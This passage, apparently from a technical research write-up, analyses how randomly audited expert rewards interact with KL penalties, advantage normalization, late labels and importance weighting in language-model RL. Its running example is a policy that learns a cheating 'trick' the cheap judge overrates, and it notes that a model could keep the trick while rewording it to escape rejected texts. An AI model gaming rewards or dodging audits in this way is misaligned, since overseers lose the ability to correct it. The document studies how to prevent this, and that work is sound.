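| One caught | 70.5 | 0.014 | 0.0006 | 0.04 |

The division shrinks a KL penalty in the reward along with the rest of the reward. It doesn't shrink a penalty in the loss, so that penalty's relative weight grows, here 132-fold after a catch. The two versions of REINFORCE++ differ in the same way.

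On average over the audits, the penalty in the reward keeps 96% of the weight it would have under a full audit, because it is present in every group where the audit catches nothing. Training therefore balances a nearly correct penalty against a normalized reward that still favours the bad output.

Yao and colleagues included the KL penalty in the reward that GRPO normalizes, using models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, and all three runs collapsed. Their theory predicts that dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the penalty the wrong weight, which varies between prompts. Groups whose outputs all earn the same reward may also have contributed. In those groups, only the penalty differs between outputs, and the division scales these differences up to unit standard deviation. The penalty coefficient β then cancels, so even a tiny β produces large advantages. If audits are rare,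 this would happen in most groups whose outputs all pass the routine test.

One proposed method computes the advantage from the reward alone and then subtracts, for each token, the penalty on that token and all later ones. On AIME 2025 problems, this raised a 30-billion-parameter model's chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts to 45%, compared with 22% with the usual loss term and 27% with no penalty. A 4-billion-parameter model did better with the usual loss term, at 51% compared with 42% with the proposed method. Under random audits, this method would still have the changing ratio shown in the table's last column, because it also divides only the reward.

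PPO can have the same problem. According to *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), the PPO code in TRL, a widely used training library, whitens advantages.

### The adaptive controller

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β after each update to hold the KL near a target:

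eₜ = clip((KLₜ − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ · (1 + 0.1 · eₜ)

Because of the clipping, β changes by at most 2% per update.

Suppose the KL target is 0.03, which the one-parameter policy reaches when it produces the bad output 38% of the time. A batch with one caught bad output then moves θ to −1.31, as in the earlier example with a learning rate of 1. The bad output's probability falls to 21% and the KL rises to 0.18, about six times the target. The controller raises β by 2%, the same increase it would make if the KL were 1.2 times the target.

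If the policy returns within a few updates, β barely changes. But if repeated corrections keep the KL high for 50 updates, β grows 2.7-fold. Starting from β = 1, this raises the share of bad outputs from the best policy under a full audit from 27% to 41%. The penalty now counteracts the experts' corrections, because the reference policy produces the bad output half the time. β falls only once the KL drops below its target, and even at the maximum rate β then needs 49 updates to return to 1. When 5% of outputs are bad, experts catch one about every 32 updates, so the next catch may well come before β has recovered.

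The opposite can happen if the reference policy rarely cheats and the trained policy has learned to cheat. A correction then brings the policy closer to the reference, so the measured KL falls and the controller lowers β. Most of the following batches contain no catch, and the weaker penalty does less to keep updates on them from moving the policy back toward cheating.

In both cases β depends on earlier audits. This does not bias a single update, since β is already fixed when experts draw the next audits. Over a run, however, the average pull towards the reference is

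E[β · k] = E[β] · E[k] + Cov(β, k)

where k is the gradient of the KL. Audit draws move both β and k, so random audits generally produce a different average pull from a full audit, even if β has the same average.

Adaptive KL controllers can also fail without audits. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), reward began to fall partway through PPO training with an adaptive controller. The policy had moved far from its starting point, and the growing KL penalty came to dominate the reward.

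*Pixelis* (2026) uses a controller that reacts faster and is affected by past errors for longer. It smooths the measured KL and adjusts β in response to both the current error and the accumulated past error, and β can range from 0.001 to 100. The accumulated error alone can raise β by up to 25% per update, and it persists until errors in the other direction cancel it.

*GuirlVG* (2025) makes β proportional to the reward, so that high-reward outputs get a stronger penalty. This improved accuracy by 1.8% over the best fixed β on a task of locating items on a screen. With scaled audits, an output recorded at −199 would get a negative coefficient, and the loss would push the model away from the reference. Because the coefficient is linear in the reward, the average over audits would still match a full audit if the rest of the code were also linear.

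### Weighting outputs by the exponential of the reward

Some methods directly use the formula for the best policy. They sample outputs, weight each by exp(r/β), and train the policy to imitate them in proportion to their weights. Advantage-weighted regression works this way, with the advantage in place of the reward.

The formula needs exp(v/β), the exponential of the average recorded reward. Random audits supply the average of the exponential instead. This has the same effect as training on the reward

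β · log E[exp(r/β)]

For the bad output with β = 1, this is log(0.99 · e¹ + 0.01 · e⁻¹⁹⁹) = 1 + log 0.99, or about +0.99, but the true value is −1. An output's weight cannot go below zero, so an audited bad output drops out of the training data but cannot offset the other 99.

| β | Effective reward of the bad output |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.99 |
| 10 | +0.90 |
| 100 | +0.13 |
| 1,000 | −0.81 |

The sign is correct only when β is above about 125. With β that large, a difference of 1 in reward changes the relative probability of two outputs by less than 1%, so training could hardly improve the policy.

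For large β, the error follows from an expansion in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In the notation used here, the effective reward is approximately

v + Var(r)/(2β)

The chance of an audit makes an output's reward a gamble, and the method favors gambles over certain rewards with the same average. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) describes such objectives as risk-seeking. The bias is far larger when the cheap judge underrates an output. If the judge gives −1 and the expert +1, an audited output is recorded as +199, which would outweigh everything else in its batch. At β = 1, the output's effective reward is about +194.

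A policy gradient with a fixed KL penalty has the same optimal policy but avoids this bias, because it uses the reward linearly. An exponential method could instead apply the audit correction to the weight rather than the reward, recording exp(c/β) + (I/p) · (exp(v/β) − exp(c/β)), which averages exactly exp(v/β). But at β = 1 an audited bad output would get a weight of −232, so the method would have to make some outputs less likely as well as imitate others.

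### Estimating the KL

Training code cannot sum over all possible outputs, so it estimates the KL from the sampled tokens. With u = π_ref/π for a token, the two most common estimators are K1 = −log u and K3 = u − 1 − log u. Both are correct on average. However, Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that differentiating such an estimate generally does not give the correct gradient, because the policy also determines which tokens are sampled.

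Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the four combinations in training on mathematics problems:

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | That of the reversed KL, token by token | Stable |

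Shah and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with β = 0.05. Putting K1 in the reward gave relative improvements of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions over putting K3 in the loss. When Yao and colleagues put K1 in the reward, training collapsed. Shah and colleagues subtracted a leave-one-out mean and did not divide by a standard deviation, which probably explains much of the difference between the two teams' results.

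These gradient errors do not depend on the audit draw, so at a given policy, random audits still match, on average, a full audit with the same estimator. But the errors affect how well the policy retains a correction, because the reversed KL penalizes a policy for giving too little probability to anything the reference does often. Suppose audits have reduced the bad output's probability from 50% to 0.5%. K3 in the loss then pushes it back up about 19 times harder than the true KL gradient would. With β = 0.04 and a full audit, training would settle at about 2% bad outputs, whereas the correct gradient would practically eliminate them.

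Some implementations also clip the log-ratio to reduce noise. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves that the clipping changes the objective in a way that more samples do not correct.

### Audit noise and errors in the reward

Large recorded rewards might seem to invite the failure described in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). The paper splits the reward into true value plus an error, and shows that a KL penalty does not keep the policy from exploiting the error if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not exponentially rare. Some policies then get an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy and being no more useful than it.

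For example, suppose a policy puts 0.1% of its probability on outputs whose error exceeds 10,000, which raises its average reward by at least 10. If the reference policy produces errors above t with probability 1/t², this requires a KL divergence of only about 0.01. If that probability is instead the light-tailed e⁻ᵗ, it requires about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty enough makes the policy's average true value arbitrarily high.

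In that setting each output has a fixed error, so a policy can learn to produce the outputs with the largest errors. Audit noise is instead drawn afresh each time an output is scored. As long as audits are independent of the text, every bad output has the same 1% chance of being recorded at −199, whatever its wording. Producing an output more often brings more lucky and unlucky draws in the same proportion, so their average stays at v. The policy therefore has no lasting error to exploit, though the KL penalty can pull it back if it has overreacted to one draw.

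Experts who reliably overrate certain outputs create an error of the first kind, and Moya and colleagues exclude such systematic errors from their guarantee. A KL penalty limits the harm by keeping the policy near the reference, but it does not correct the reward, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses. An adaptive controller is no safer in this respect. Kwa and colleagues think holding the KL at a finite target would probably leave almost no gain in true value when errors are heavy-tailed.

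Two open reward models showed no clear sign of heavy tails, though other reward models may have them. A bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. As with reward clipping, the trainer can safely apply the bound before dividing by p.

### KL terms in recent training

Practice in 2025 and 2026 is divided on whether to use a KL penalty. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) still describes one as part of the standard GRPO update, and *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) trains with a KL coefficient of β = 0.04. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a penalty collapsed on small tasks with rewards only at the end. The penalty in that paper measured distance from the policy that had produced the samples, so it stabilized repeated updates on the same batch but did not limit total drift.

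Other training runs omit the KL penalty. DAPO dropped it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length may need to move far from its starting point. *DeepTool* (2026) includes the term in its formula but sets β to 0. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it because a second model would not fit in the memory of its two processors. Li and colleagues also trained without it on Countdown-Code, so their audit results there do not show how a penalty would interact with the corrections.

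In *Kevin* (2025), which trains a model to write GPU code, a KL coefficient of just 0.001 made the reward level off. The researchers instead clipped the gradient norm aggressively, which kept training stable. With random audits, replacing the penalty with clipping would be a bad choice, because aggressive clipping removes most of the average correction, which a fixed KL penalty leaves intact.

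## Late expert labels and stale samples

A trainer can't compute the recorded reward for an audited output until the expert has finished reviewing it, which may take hours or days. Training moves much faster. In one run reported in *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model completed 250 training steps in 25.4 hours. If an expert took a day to judge an output from the start of such a run, the verdict would arrive about 236 steps later, when the run was nearly over.

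By the time an expert labels an output, the policy has changed. Let μ be the policy that produced the output and π the current one. Researchers call the output stale and usually measure its staleness by the number of updates between μ and π.

### What each choice does to the average

Waiting for every verdict keeps the average correct, because the policy does not change in the meantime. But at one day per step, 250 steps would take more than eight months.

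Otherwise, the trainer can use the cheap reward at once and add the correction, (v − c)/p, when the verdict arrives. Suppose the one-parameter policy produced the bad output 10% of the time when the audited samples were drawn. The cheap reward has since raised this to 50%. With instant verdicts, the average gradient would now be −0.25, made up of +0.25 from the cheap rewards and −0.5 from the corrections. Late verdicts give the following averages:

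| Treatment of late verdicts | Corrections | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 0 | +0.25 |
| Apply them without reweighting | −0.1 | +0.15 |
| Multiply each by π/μ | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Without reweighting, the corrections reflect how often the old policy produced the bad output. In this example, if the bad output has more than doubled in frequency since then, the corrections are too weak to reverse the cheap reward. If its frequency has fallen from 50% to 10%, they are five times too strong, and the average gradient is −0.81 instead of −0.09.

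Zhang, Kim and colleagues dropped the ratio on Countdown without harm, but their outputs were at most one update old.

Multiplying by π/μ works because the old policy sampled outputs in proportion to μ, so μ cancels and leaves the average under the current policy, π. This requires the old policy to have had some chance of producing every output the current policy can produce. If the model has discovered a trick since the samples were drawn, the late expert labels don't cover it, and no weighting can correct for the gap.

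### The ratio for a long output

For an output of L tokens, the exact weight is a product of token ratios:

W = (π(y₁)/μ(y₁)) · (π(y₂)/μ(y₂)) · … · (π(y_L)/μ(y_L))

where each probability is conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Small differences compound. The table shows W when every token ratio is 1.01 or 0.99, and what becomes of the running example's correction of −2/0.01 = −200.

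| Tokens | W at 1.01 | Correction | W at 0.99 | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | −541 | 0.37 | −73 |
| 500 | 145 | −29,000 | 0.0066 | −1.3 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | −4.2 million | 0.00004 | −0.009 |

Real token ratios lie on both sides of 1, so the product usually grows or shrinks more slowly. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the ratios are independent and each has variance δ, the variance of W is (1 + δ)^L − 1. With a standard deviation of 0.05 per token and 1,000 tokens, the average of W² is about 12. If W is unrelated to the correction, weighting by W also makes the average squared correction about 12 times as large. If experts judge one output in 100 late, the gradient is then roughly as noisy as if they had judged one in 1,200 instantly.

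PPO and GRPO avoid the product of ratios by weighting each token only by its own ratio. This ignores how likely the current policy is to have written the preceding text. Suppose the first token determines whether an output will be bad, and its probability has risen from 10% to 50%. That token gets a weight of 5, but the later tokens get a weight of about 1 when they should also get 5.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues propose a compromise that weights each token by the product of the ratios up to that token. They prove that this is unbiased if the token's advantage depends only on the text so far. But an expert's verdict on a finished output also depends on the text that follows, so their weighting credits a token for the continuations the old policy would have written, not those the current policy would write. Their experiments also reward whole answers, so the proof does not cover them, though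 the method had the best average score on mathematics benchmarks at both model sizes they tried.

The trainer must also save the old probabilities, because the old parameters may be gone when the expert's label arrives. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) factors the ratio into real policy change and the mismatch between sampling and training software. Separating the two requires probabilities that the training software computed with the old parameters.

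### Truncated weights and V-trace

The usual remedy for large weights is to replace the ratio π/μ with min(ρ̄, π/μ), where ρ̄ is a fixed cap. The cap lowers the weight only for outputs that have become more common, including any trick that the policy uses more often before the expert labels arrive. In the example, the bad output's ratio is 5. With a cap of 1, the average is +0.15, the same as without reweighting. The average is correctly negative only if the cap is above 2.5.

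The average is more likely to have the right sign if the trainer holds back the cheap reward until the verdict arrives and gives both the same weight. With a cap of 1, the average is then −0.05, which is too small in magnitude but has the right sign. The ratio does not depend on the pending audit draw, so random audits match, on average, a full audit with the same delay and cap. The trainer should cap the ratio before dividing by p, because a cap of 10 on the combined weight W/p would remove nine-tenths of the audit factor even from a fresh sample.

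Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, made truncated weights popular with V-trace, a method for training game-playing agents on experience from slightly older policies. V-trace adjusts the critic's targets as well as the policy gradient. With a cap of ρ̄, the critic learns the value of neither π nor μ but of a policy in between:

π̃(y) ∝ min(ρ̄ · μ(y), π(y))

In the example, a cap of 1 gives the bad output a weight of 0.1 and the good one 0.5, so the critic evaluates a policy that produces the bad output 17% of the time. The average expert value under that policy is −0.17, compared with −0.5 under the current policy.

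The bias was worth accepting in the IMPALA experiments. A cap of 1 worked better than caps of 10 or 100. When half of each batch came from stored older experience, V-trace scored highest on four of five tasks. On a laser tag game, it scored 34.5, compared with 2.8 without correction.

Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan (2019), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay*, prove that V-trace can nevertheless settle on the wrong policy, even with a perfect critic. In effect, it multiplies the value of each action by min(1, ρ̄μ/π), where μ is the action's probability under the policy that generated the data, π is its probability under the current policy, and ρ̄ is the cap. With a cap of 1, an action worth 1 whose probability has risen from 10% to 50% counts as only 0.2. An alternative worth 0.5 that has become less likely keeps its full value, so training shifts back towards the worse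 action.

Their remedy is to mix in fresh experience. In their tests, making one-eighth of each batch fresh was enough for stable learning, while training on stored experience alone did much worse. This remedy does not carry over to late audits, because fresh outputs have no expert verdicts yet and would contribute only non-expert rewards.

*Retroactive Advantage Correction* (Raj, 2026) is the proposal closest to late audits. Training starts from a fast reward, and when a slow verdict arrives, the code adds the difference between the two to the next update. It first multiplies that difference by a ratio capped at 1 and by a factor that declines with the verdict's age. Raj proves that the total correction is unbiased if the weights over all possible delays sum to one. Otherwise it falls short by the missing share. With the default ageing factor, exp(−delay/1000), a verdict loses half its weight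 after 693 updates. At that delay, the average reward of a bad output in the running example is zero.

The proof also assumes that the capped ratio averages 1 for each output. With a cap of 1, this cannot hold for any output that has become less likely. For outputs that have become more likely, the cap removes the extra weight required for the current policy's gradient.

Raj tested the method on a small simulated problem with an average delay of 25 updates:

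| Method | Policy error | Time relative to discarding |
|---|---|---|
| Discard late verdicts | 0.045 | 1 |
| Wait for them | 0.0017 | 26 |
| Add them to the next update | 0.0009 | 1 |

The uncertainty intervals for the last two methods overlap widely, so the clear advantage over waiting is speed. The comparison also held the ratio at 1, so it doesn't include the effect of a changing policy.

### Staleness in language-model training

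Many language-model trainers use somewhat stale samples even when rewards are instant. In an asynchronous system, some processors generate outputs while others update the policy, so updates aren't held up until the longest output is finished. *AReaL* cut training time by up to a factor of 2.77 this way.

Standard PPO uses one ratio both to correct for old samples and to limit the update. Fu and colleagues separate these jobs with a third policy, π_prox, which is the policy just before the current training step:

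(π_prox/μ) · min(uA, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A), with u = π/π_prox

The first factor reweights the old sample, and clipping applies only to the change since π_prox. On the first update of each step, u is 1, so clipping does not change the average over random audits, whereas a single ratio might already be outside the clipping range. The first factor is still computed separately for each token, so the bias from ignoring the preceding text remains.

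Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different limits on sample staleness, measured in training steps. With no staleness allowed, the model scored 42.0 on AIME 2024.

| Maximum staleness | Single ratio | Separate ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| Unlimited | 34.0 | 36.9 |

Each score comes from one run, which may explain why, with a single ratio, a limit of 4 did worse than a limit of 8. Separate ratios help, but the score still falls once the limit exceeds 8.

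Later methods are biased in different ways. *LlamaRL* (2025) caps each token's ratio at a fixed value, and raising the cap reduces bias but adds noise. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) scales down a whole group of outputs when the group's average weight is too high, so the bias disappears as groups grow. *Stale but Stable* (2026) allows less change for highly stale tokens.

*COPC* (2026) adds that advantages also become stale. When 10% of outputs were bad, the average expert value was −0.1, so a bad output's advantage was −0.9. Now that half are bad, that advantage is −0.5. An outdated baseline is harmless on average if the weight W is exact, but if the weight is approximate, the errors in the baseline and the weight multiply. A method that corrects both errors stayed stable at a staleness of 64 updates and ran 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO.

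Simple corrections look weaker in other measurements. *GAC* (2026) reports that, with an 8-billion-parameter model and a staleness of 16, existing methods scored 4 to 5 points below training on fresh samples. Its own method, which adjusts updates that stay too closely aligned with earlier ones, came within 0.1 points of fresh-sample training. At a staleness of 32, uncorrected GRPO collapsed.

The damage from stale samples depends on the learning rate as well as the number of updates, because a higher rate moves the policy further in each update. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters without staleness correction, refreshing the sampling policy every 8, 16 or 32 updates. Runs were stable when this interval times the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or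 more. Unstable runs could improve at first, and a lower learning rate sometimes only postponed the collapse.

If the same rule held for verdicts that arrive 240 updates late, the learning rate would have to be about 10⁻⁸, a fifth of the lowest rate tested. That is a long extrapolation, and the limit may differ when only the corrections are late. These language-model experiments used automatic rewards that arrived promptly, so they did not measure the effect of slow human verdicts.

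A trainer could instead use late expert labels to improve the cheap judge. But Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a reward model trained on an older policy's outputs becomes inaccurate as the policy changes, which also distorts the policy gradient. They repeatedly retrained the reward model on the same human labels, using importance weights to correct for the change in policy. This improved both the reward model and the final policy, although the weights can correct only for outputs that the old policy could have produced.

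### When easy cases come back first

Even exact reweighting for staleness does not correct for missing verdicts. If experts judge easy cases faster, the verdicts available at a deadline are not a random sample of the audits. Let s be the chance that an audited output's verdict arrives in time. The chance that an output is audited and its verdict arrives in time is then p · s. This is the real audit rate, and the trainer must divide by it instead of p. As before, dividing by any other number multiplies the average correction by the ratio of the real rate to that number.

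Consider two equally common kinds of bad output, both with c = +1 and v = −1. Experts return 90% of verdicts on an obvious trick before the deadline but only 10% on a subtle one. With p = 0.01, the average rewards are:

| Divisor | Obvious trick | Subtle trick |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, the audit probability | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| 0.005, the average chance of a timely verdict | −2.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.009 and 0.001, each kind's own chance | −1 | −1 |

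Dividing by the audit probability makes training discourage the obvious trick but reward the subtle one. Dividing instead by the average chance of a timely verdict hides this problem, because the average reward over all bad outputs is then exactly −1. Raj's method has this weakness if easy and hard cases come from the same source, since it assigns delay probabilities to sources rather than to individual cases. The correct divisors solve the problem on average, but a subtle trick that is caught then receives a reward of −1,999 in training.

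Trainers would have to estimate s from past response times, using features they know before the verdict, such as the length of the output or the type of task. This fails if response time also depends on the verdict. For example, a reviewer may be able to reject a program after finding one flaw but have to read all of it before approving it.

Asynchronous systems already show a similar pattern when generating answers. *DORA* (2026) reports that fresh answers passed 58.9% of the time and answers one policy version old passed 55.6%. The gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. The older answers were typically 47% longer, so they were more likely to finish after a policy update. A rule that discards the stalest answers can therefore remove a disproportionate share of hard cases. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes a system that uses staleness to decide which answers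 to reject first.

The trainer can avoid this selection by holding a batch's verdicts until nearly all have arrived, but the slowest cases then determine how stale the whole batch becomes. Accepting each verdict whenever it arrives also keeps the hard cases, but their corrections are older, so a cap on the ratio removes more of them if the subtle trick has spread since. *AReaL* limits staleness by delaying new generation requests instead of discarding finished outputs. A trainer could similarly stop producing new outputs until the experts had cleared their backlog.

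## Weighting a sample more against drawing it more often

Many of the problems in the training loop arise because one audited output carries a weight of 100. A trainer could instead use such outputs 100 times as often, each time with a weight of 1. The average gradient would be the same, but no single update would have to be unusually large.

Paul Christiano suggested a similar exchange for rewards that vary with the stakes. A user might pay 1¢ to change one decision and $10,000 to change another. If a $10,000 decision comes up once for every million 1¢ decisions, the two kinds matter equally overall. Christiano proposed showing the model the high-stakes decisions more often in training and scaling their rewards down by the same factor. If each kind made up half of the training decisions, every decision would count for about 2¢, and an ordinary algorithm could handle them. He added that when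 high-stakes decisions are very rare, the model still has few of them to learn from.

A commenter objected that the trainer must know in advance which decisions have high stakes. The commenter tentatively suggested reducing an unexpectedly large reward and sampling such decisions more often in future.

With random audits, a correction of −2 becomes −200 because of the sampling, not because the stakes are higher. To draw audited outputs more often, the trainer has to pay for more audits or reuse outputs that experts have already checked.

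### Why a large weight is less stable

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, consider two groups that should count for shares a₁ and a₂ of the loss but make up shares f₁ and f₂ of the data. Reweighting multiplies each example's gradient by a/f for its group. Resampling draws the groups in proportions a₁ and a₂ and uses no weights. The average gradient is the same, but for group gradients g₁ and g₂ the average squared gradients differ:

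reweighting: a₁²g₁²/f₁ + a₂²g₂²/f₂

resampling: a₁g₁² + a₂g₂²

If a group makes up 1% of the data but should count for half, and the gradients for the group and the rest are +1 and −1, the variance of a single-sample gradient estimate is 25.25 with reweighting and 1 when the group is drawn half the time.

The paper illustrates the consequences with a loss that has two valleys, at −1 and +1. One group of examples affects the loss only in the left valley, and the other only in the right. The right-hand group should count for 60% of the total, which makes its valley deeper. Because it supplies only 10% of the data, its examples get a weight of 6. The learning rate is 0.5.

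Near +1, an update on a right-hand example multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2, and the other 90% of updates leave it unchanged. The average signed distance shrinks by a factor of 0.7 per update, as with resampling. But the average squared distance grows by a factor of 0.9 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, while with resampling it shrinks by a factor of 0.55. From a starting point 0.1 away from the minimum, five right-hand examples are enough to move the parameter into the left valley. The weight there is only 0.44, so training settles in the worse minimum.

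Under the simplified stability conditions for this example, resampling is stable if the learning rate is at most 2, and reweighting is stable if the learning rate times the weight is at most 2. With a weight of 100, the highest stable learning rate is therefore 100 times lower for reweighting than for resampling.

A lower learning rate may not be enough. In a second example with the same proportions, the variance of the gradient noise is about 182 times larger around the better minimum than around the worse one. The noise repeatedly pushes the parameter away from the better minimum but rarely away from the worse one, so in the long run training ends up near the worse one.

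An and colleagues also compared the methods on real data, using Adam. They trained a network to predict which bank customers would open a deposit account, and measured how often it ranked a customer who opened one above a customer who didn't. The score was 0.952 with resampling, 0.931 with reweighting and 0.928 with neither. When predicting house prices, the average error with resampling was 12% lower than with the best of three reweighted versions. The bank experiment used Adam's default settings, so a better learning rate might have helped reweighting.

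The same difference appears in language training. In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to translate English into Czech, with 56 million sentence pairs, and Romanian, with 600,000. At their strongest setting, they either gave each Romanian pair about 27 times the weight it would have had in proportion to the data, or drew it about 27 times as often. The variance of the gradient's length was 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with resampling. The model learned faster with resampling, but both methods reached the same loss given enough steps. The model also overfitted more easily with resampling, because training repeated the same small set of Romanian sentences.

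### Weights that fade

A large weight can also lose its effect as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to tell cats from dogs with 5,000 pictures of each, and weighted the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most ratios. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. The 82% is slightly inflated because each weighted model's prediction was a majority vote over nine seeds.

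The reason lies in cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. For an example that the model classifies correctly by a margin m, the loss is roughly e^(−m). A weight of w changes this to e^(−(m − log w)), so a weight of 100 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 4.6. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing all the margins, and a fixed difference of 4.6 matters less and less. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove that linear models trained on such data converge to the same boundary for any bounded weights. The influence of the weights shrinks only logarithmically with training time, so it can last through a short run.

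Repeating an example does not avoid this problem. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues point out in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) that giving an example a whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating it that many times, and repetition does not move the final decision boundary. Byrd and Lipton did find a lasting effect when they removed examples of one class, which changes the set of distinct examples the network has to fit.

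In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored part of the effect of weighting. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. This fits the explanation, since only the L2 penalty stops the margins from growing indefinitely. Byrd and Lipton found this remedy unsatisfying because it makes the effective weight depend on an unrelated setting. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, found that L2 regularization helped only when the training classes were balanced.

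Wang and colleagues change the loss instead. If the loss for a large margin m is 1/m, a weight of 100 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 100, which still matters however large the margins become. On two image tasks with ten random seeds each, their method beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. But the weights that worked best differed from the unbiased ones. Their theory calls for weighting by the cube of the imbalance between classes, so when one class is ten times as common as the other, the rarer class gets a weight of 1,000 instead of the unbiased 10.

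### How far this applies to a policy

Weights lose their effect when a model can fit all its training examples. A model cannot do this with random audits, because it can't tell from a bad output's text whether the experts will check it. Xu and colleagues prove that when a linear model cannot separate the data, the weights determine the solution. The audit weights should therefore keep their effect as long as the policy trains on fresh outputs.

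They might lose it if the trainer stored a set of outputs and trained on them many times. A large model could memorize which texts the experts had rejected, make those exact texts less likely and keep producing the trick with different wording. A few passes are probably not enough for this. In Byrd and Lipton's test with the language model BERT, which usually trains for three or four passes, the most strongly weighted versions took over 100 passes to settle.

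Repeating a penalty carries a further risk that classification doesn't have. In the one-parameter example, ∇ log π for the bad output is 1 − π, which approaches 1 as the output becomes rare. A stored penalty therefore produces its largest updates when the policy has almost stopped producing the output. Fresh sampling offsets this because a rare output seldom appears in a batch.

The stability argument applies more directly to reinforcement learning, since it depends on the size of single updates and not on driving a loss to zero. An and colleagues tested it on one reinforcement learning problem, estimating the value of a policy from another policy's moves around a ring of 32 positions. The reweighted estimates got worse when the two policies differed more, while the resampled ones hardly changed. But both policies were fixed, so the test does not show what happens when the updates change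 the data.

### Repeating a caught output

Suppose the trainer gives every bad output its initial reward of +1 and, for each audit, adds 100 copies of a −2 correction. If all the copies go into the same batch and the code still divides by the original number of outputs, the batch gradient is the same as if one correction had a weight of 100. Gradient clipping and Adam therefore have the same effect in both cases.

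Steps that act on individual rewards give different results when a sample is copied than when it is given more weight. With copies, a cap at ±10 no longer affects the correction. Whitening the enlarged batch also does less damage, but in the earlier batch of 32 bad and 32 good outputs, the average advantage of a bad output only falls from +0.69 to +0.48. Copying also doesn't help in most batches, because they contain no correction to copy.

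Spreading the copies over time helps more. In the earlier example with batches of 64 bad outputs and a clipping threshold of 1, suppose each correction appears once in each of 100 successive batches. After the first 100 batches, each batch contains about 64 corrections from recent audits, and its gradient averages −1, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

| How the correction enters training | Average gradient after clipping |
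|---|---|
| Once, with a weight of 100 | +0.05 |
| As 100 copies in one batch | +0.05 |
| As one copy in each of 100 batches | −0.90 |
| Full audit | −1 |

Spreading the correction over many updates also helps with Adam. In the earlier example with an audit every 100 updates, it gives a steady gradient of −1, so the parameter moves by −100 learning rates per 100 updates, as it would under a full audit. With the correction in a single spike and β₂ = 0.95, the parameter moved by +4.4 learning rates.

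These figures assume that the policy barely changes over 100 batches. If it does change, the old copies must be weighted by the ratio π/μ, which makes the weights unequal again. *TeamTR* (2026) reused attempts from before the updates while training three language-model agents one after another. The effective sample size (the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative) was 42% of the batch after one agent's update and 18% after two. The largest weight was 312. The method therefore draws new attempts after each agent's update.

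Spreading also delays the correction, so the average gradient favours the bad output for the first 50 batches of training. A hundred copies still contain only one expert judgment, so if chance produces too many or too few catches, the total update is wrong by the same amount as it would be without spreading.

The trainer must also avoid counting the audit factor twice. If each of the 100 copies kept its weight of 100, the correction would total −20,000. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes this error in a method that duplicates promising partial answers during generation. Each copy keeps the training weight of its original, so with N candidates, k rounds of duplication can inflate the weight on an early passage by a factor of up to Nᵏ. This inflation doesn't show up in the loss or the standard diagnostics.

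### Auditing some outputs more often

Raising the audit probability p lowers the weight without reusing old outputs. Suppose the trainer suspects that a trick is likely on 5% of prompts. Auditing outputs on those prompts at 10% and all others at 0.53% takes as many expert checks as auditing everything at 1%. On the suspected prompts, a correction shrinks from −200 to −20 and its variance falls from 396 to 36. If the trick occurs on other prompts, the correction grows to −380 and its variance rises to 756.

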